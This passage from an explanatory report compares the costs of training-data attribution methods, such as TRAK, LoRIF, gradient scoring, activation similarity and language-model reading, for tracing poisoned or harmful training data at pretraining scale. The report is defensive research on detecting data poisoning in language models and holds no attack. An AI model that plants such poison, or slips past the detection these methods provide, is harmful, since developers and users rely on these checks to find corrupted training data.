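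Their work also shows that a method that works on a small data set may fail on a large one. In an earlier test, TRAK had to find sentences that stated a given fact. With 300 wrong candidates per fact, it scored 0.401 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When it searched 19.6 million sentences, its score fell to 0.001. Methods that find poison among a few thousand examples could also fail on much larger data sets.

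The largest model is Apertus-70B, an open language model with 70 billion parameters. *LoRIF* reports that scoring the model's 3.8 million fine-tuning examples took up to 200 hours on two GPUs. Each example is limited to 512 tokens, so together they contain at most 1.9 billion tokens, little more than 1% of the corpus that Chang and colleagues used.

Both projects are small compared with current pretraining. The 160 billion tokens are about 1% of the 15.1 trillion that the K2 Team used for its largest model. At the pace of the Apertus experiment, scoring 15.1 trillion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model would take at least 3.1 million GPU-hours, or nearly $8 million at $2.50 per hour. A large AI company could afford that, though the scoring would take about as much computing as training the model again. Storing the results at the size Chang and colleagues chose would take roughly 9,000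 terabytes.

### The price of reading the documents instead

Reading every document with a language model costs about as much as gradient-based attribution. When Goodfire searched 378,000 pairs of answers for the cause of one harmful behavior, it paid $500 for a language model to read them, compared with about $320 for the gradient method and $30 for activation similarity, not counting the cost of finding the activation pattern to look for. For a billion pairs, the three methods would cost about $1.3 million, $850,000 and $80,000.

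A developer who thinks of a new kind of harm can check for it quickly with stored gradients, but a language model would have to read the documents again. However, the developer can reuse the language model's judgments for every model trained on the same documents, while gradients apply to only one model. For five models trained on the same billion pairs, having a language model read the pairs once would still cost about $1.3 million, while the gradient method would cost about $4.2 million.
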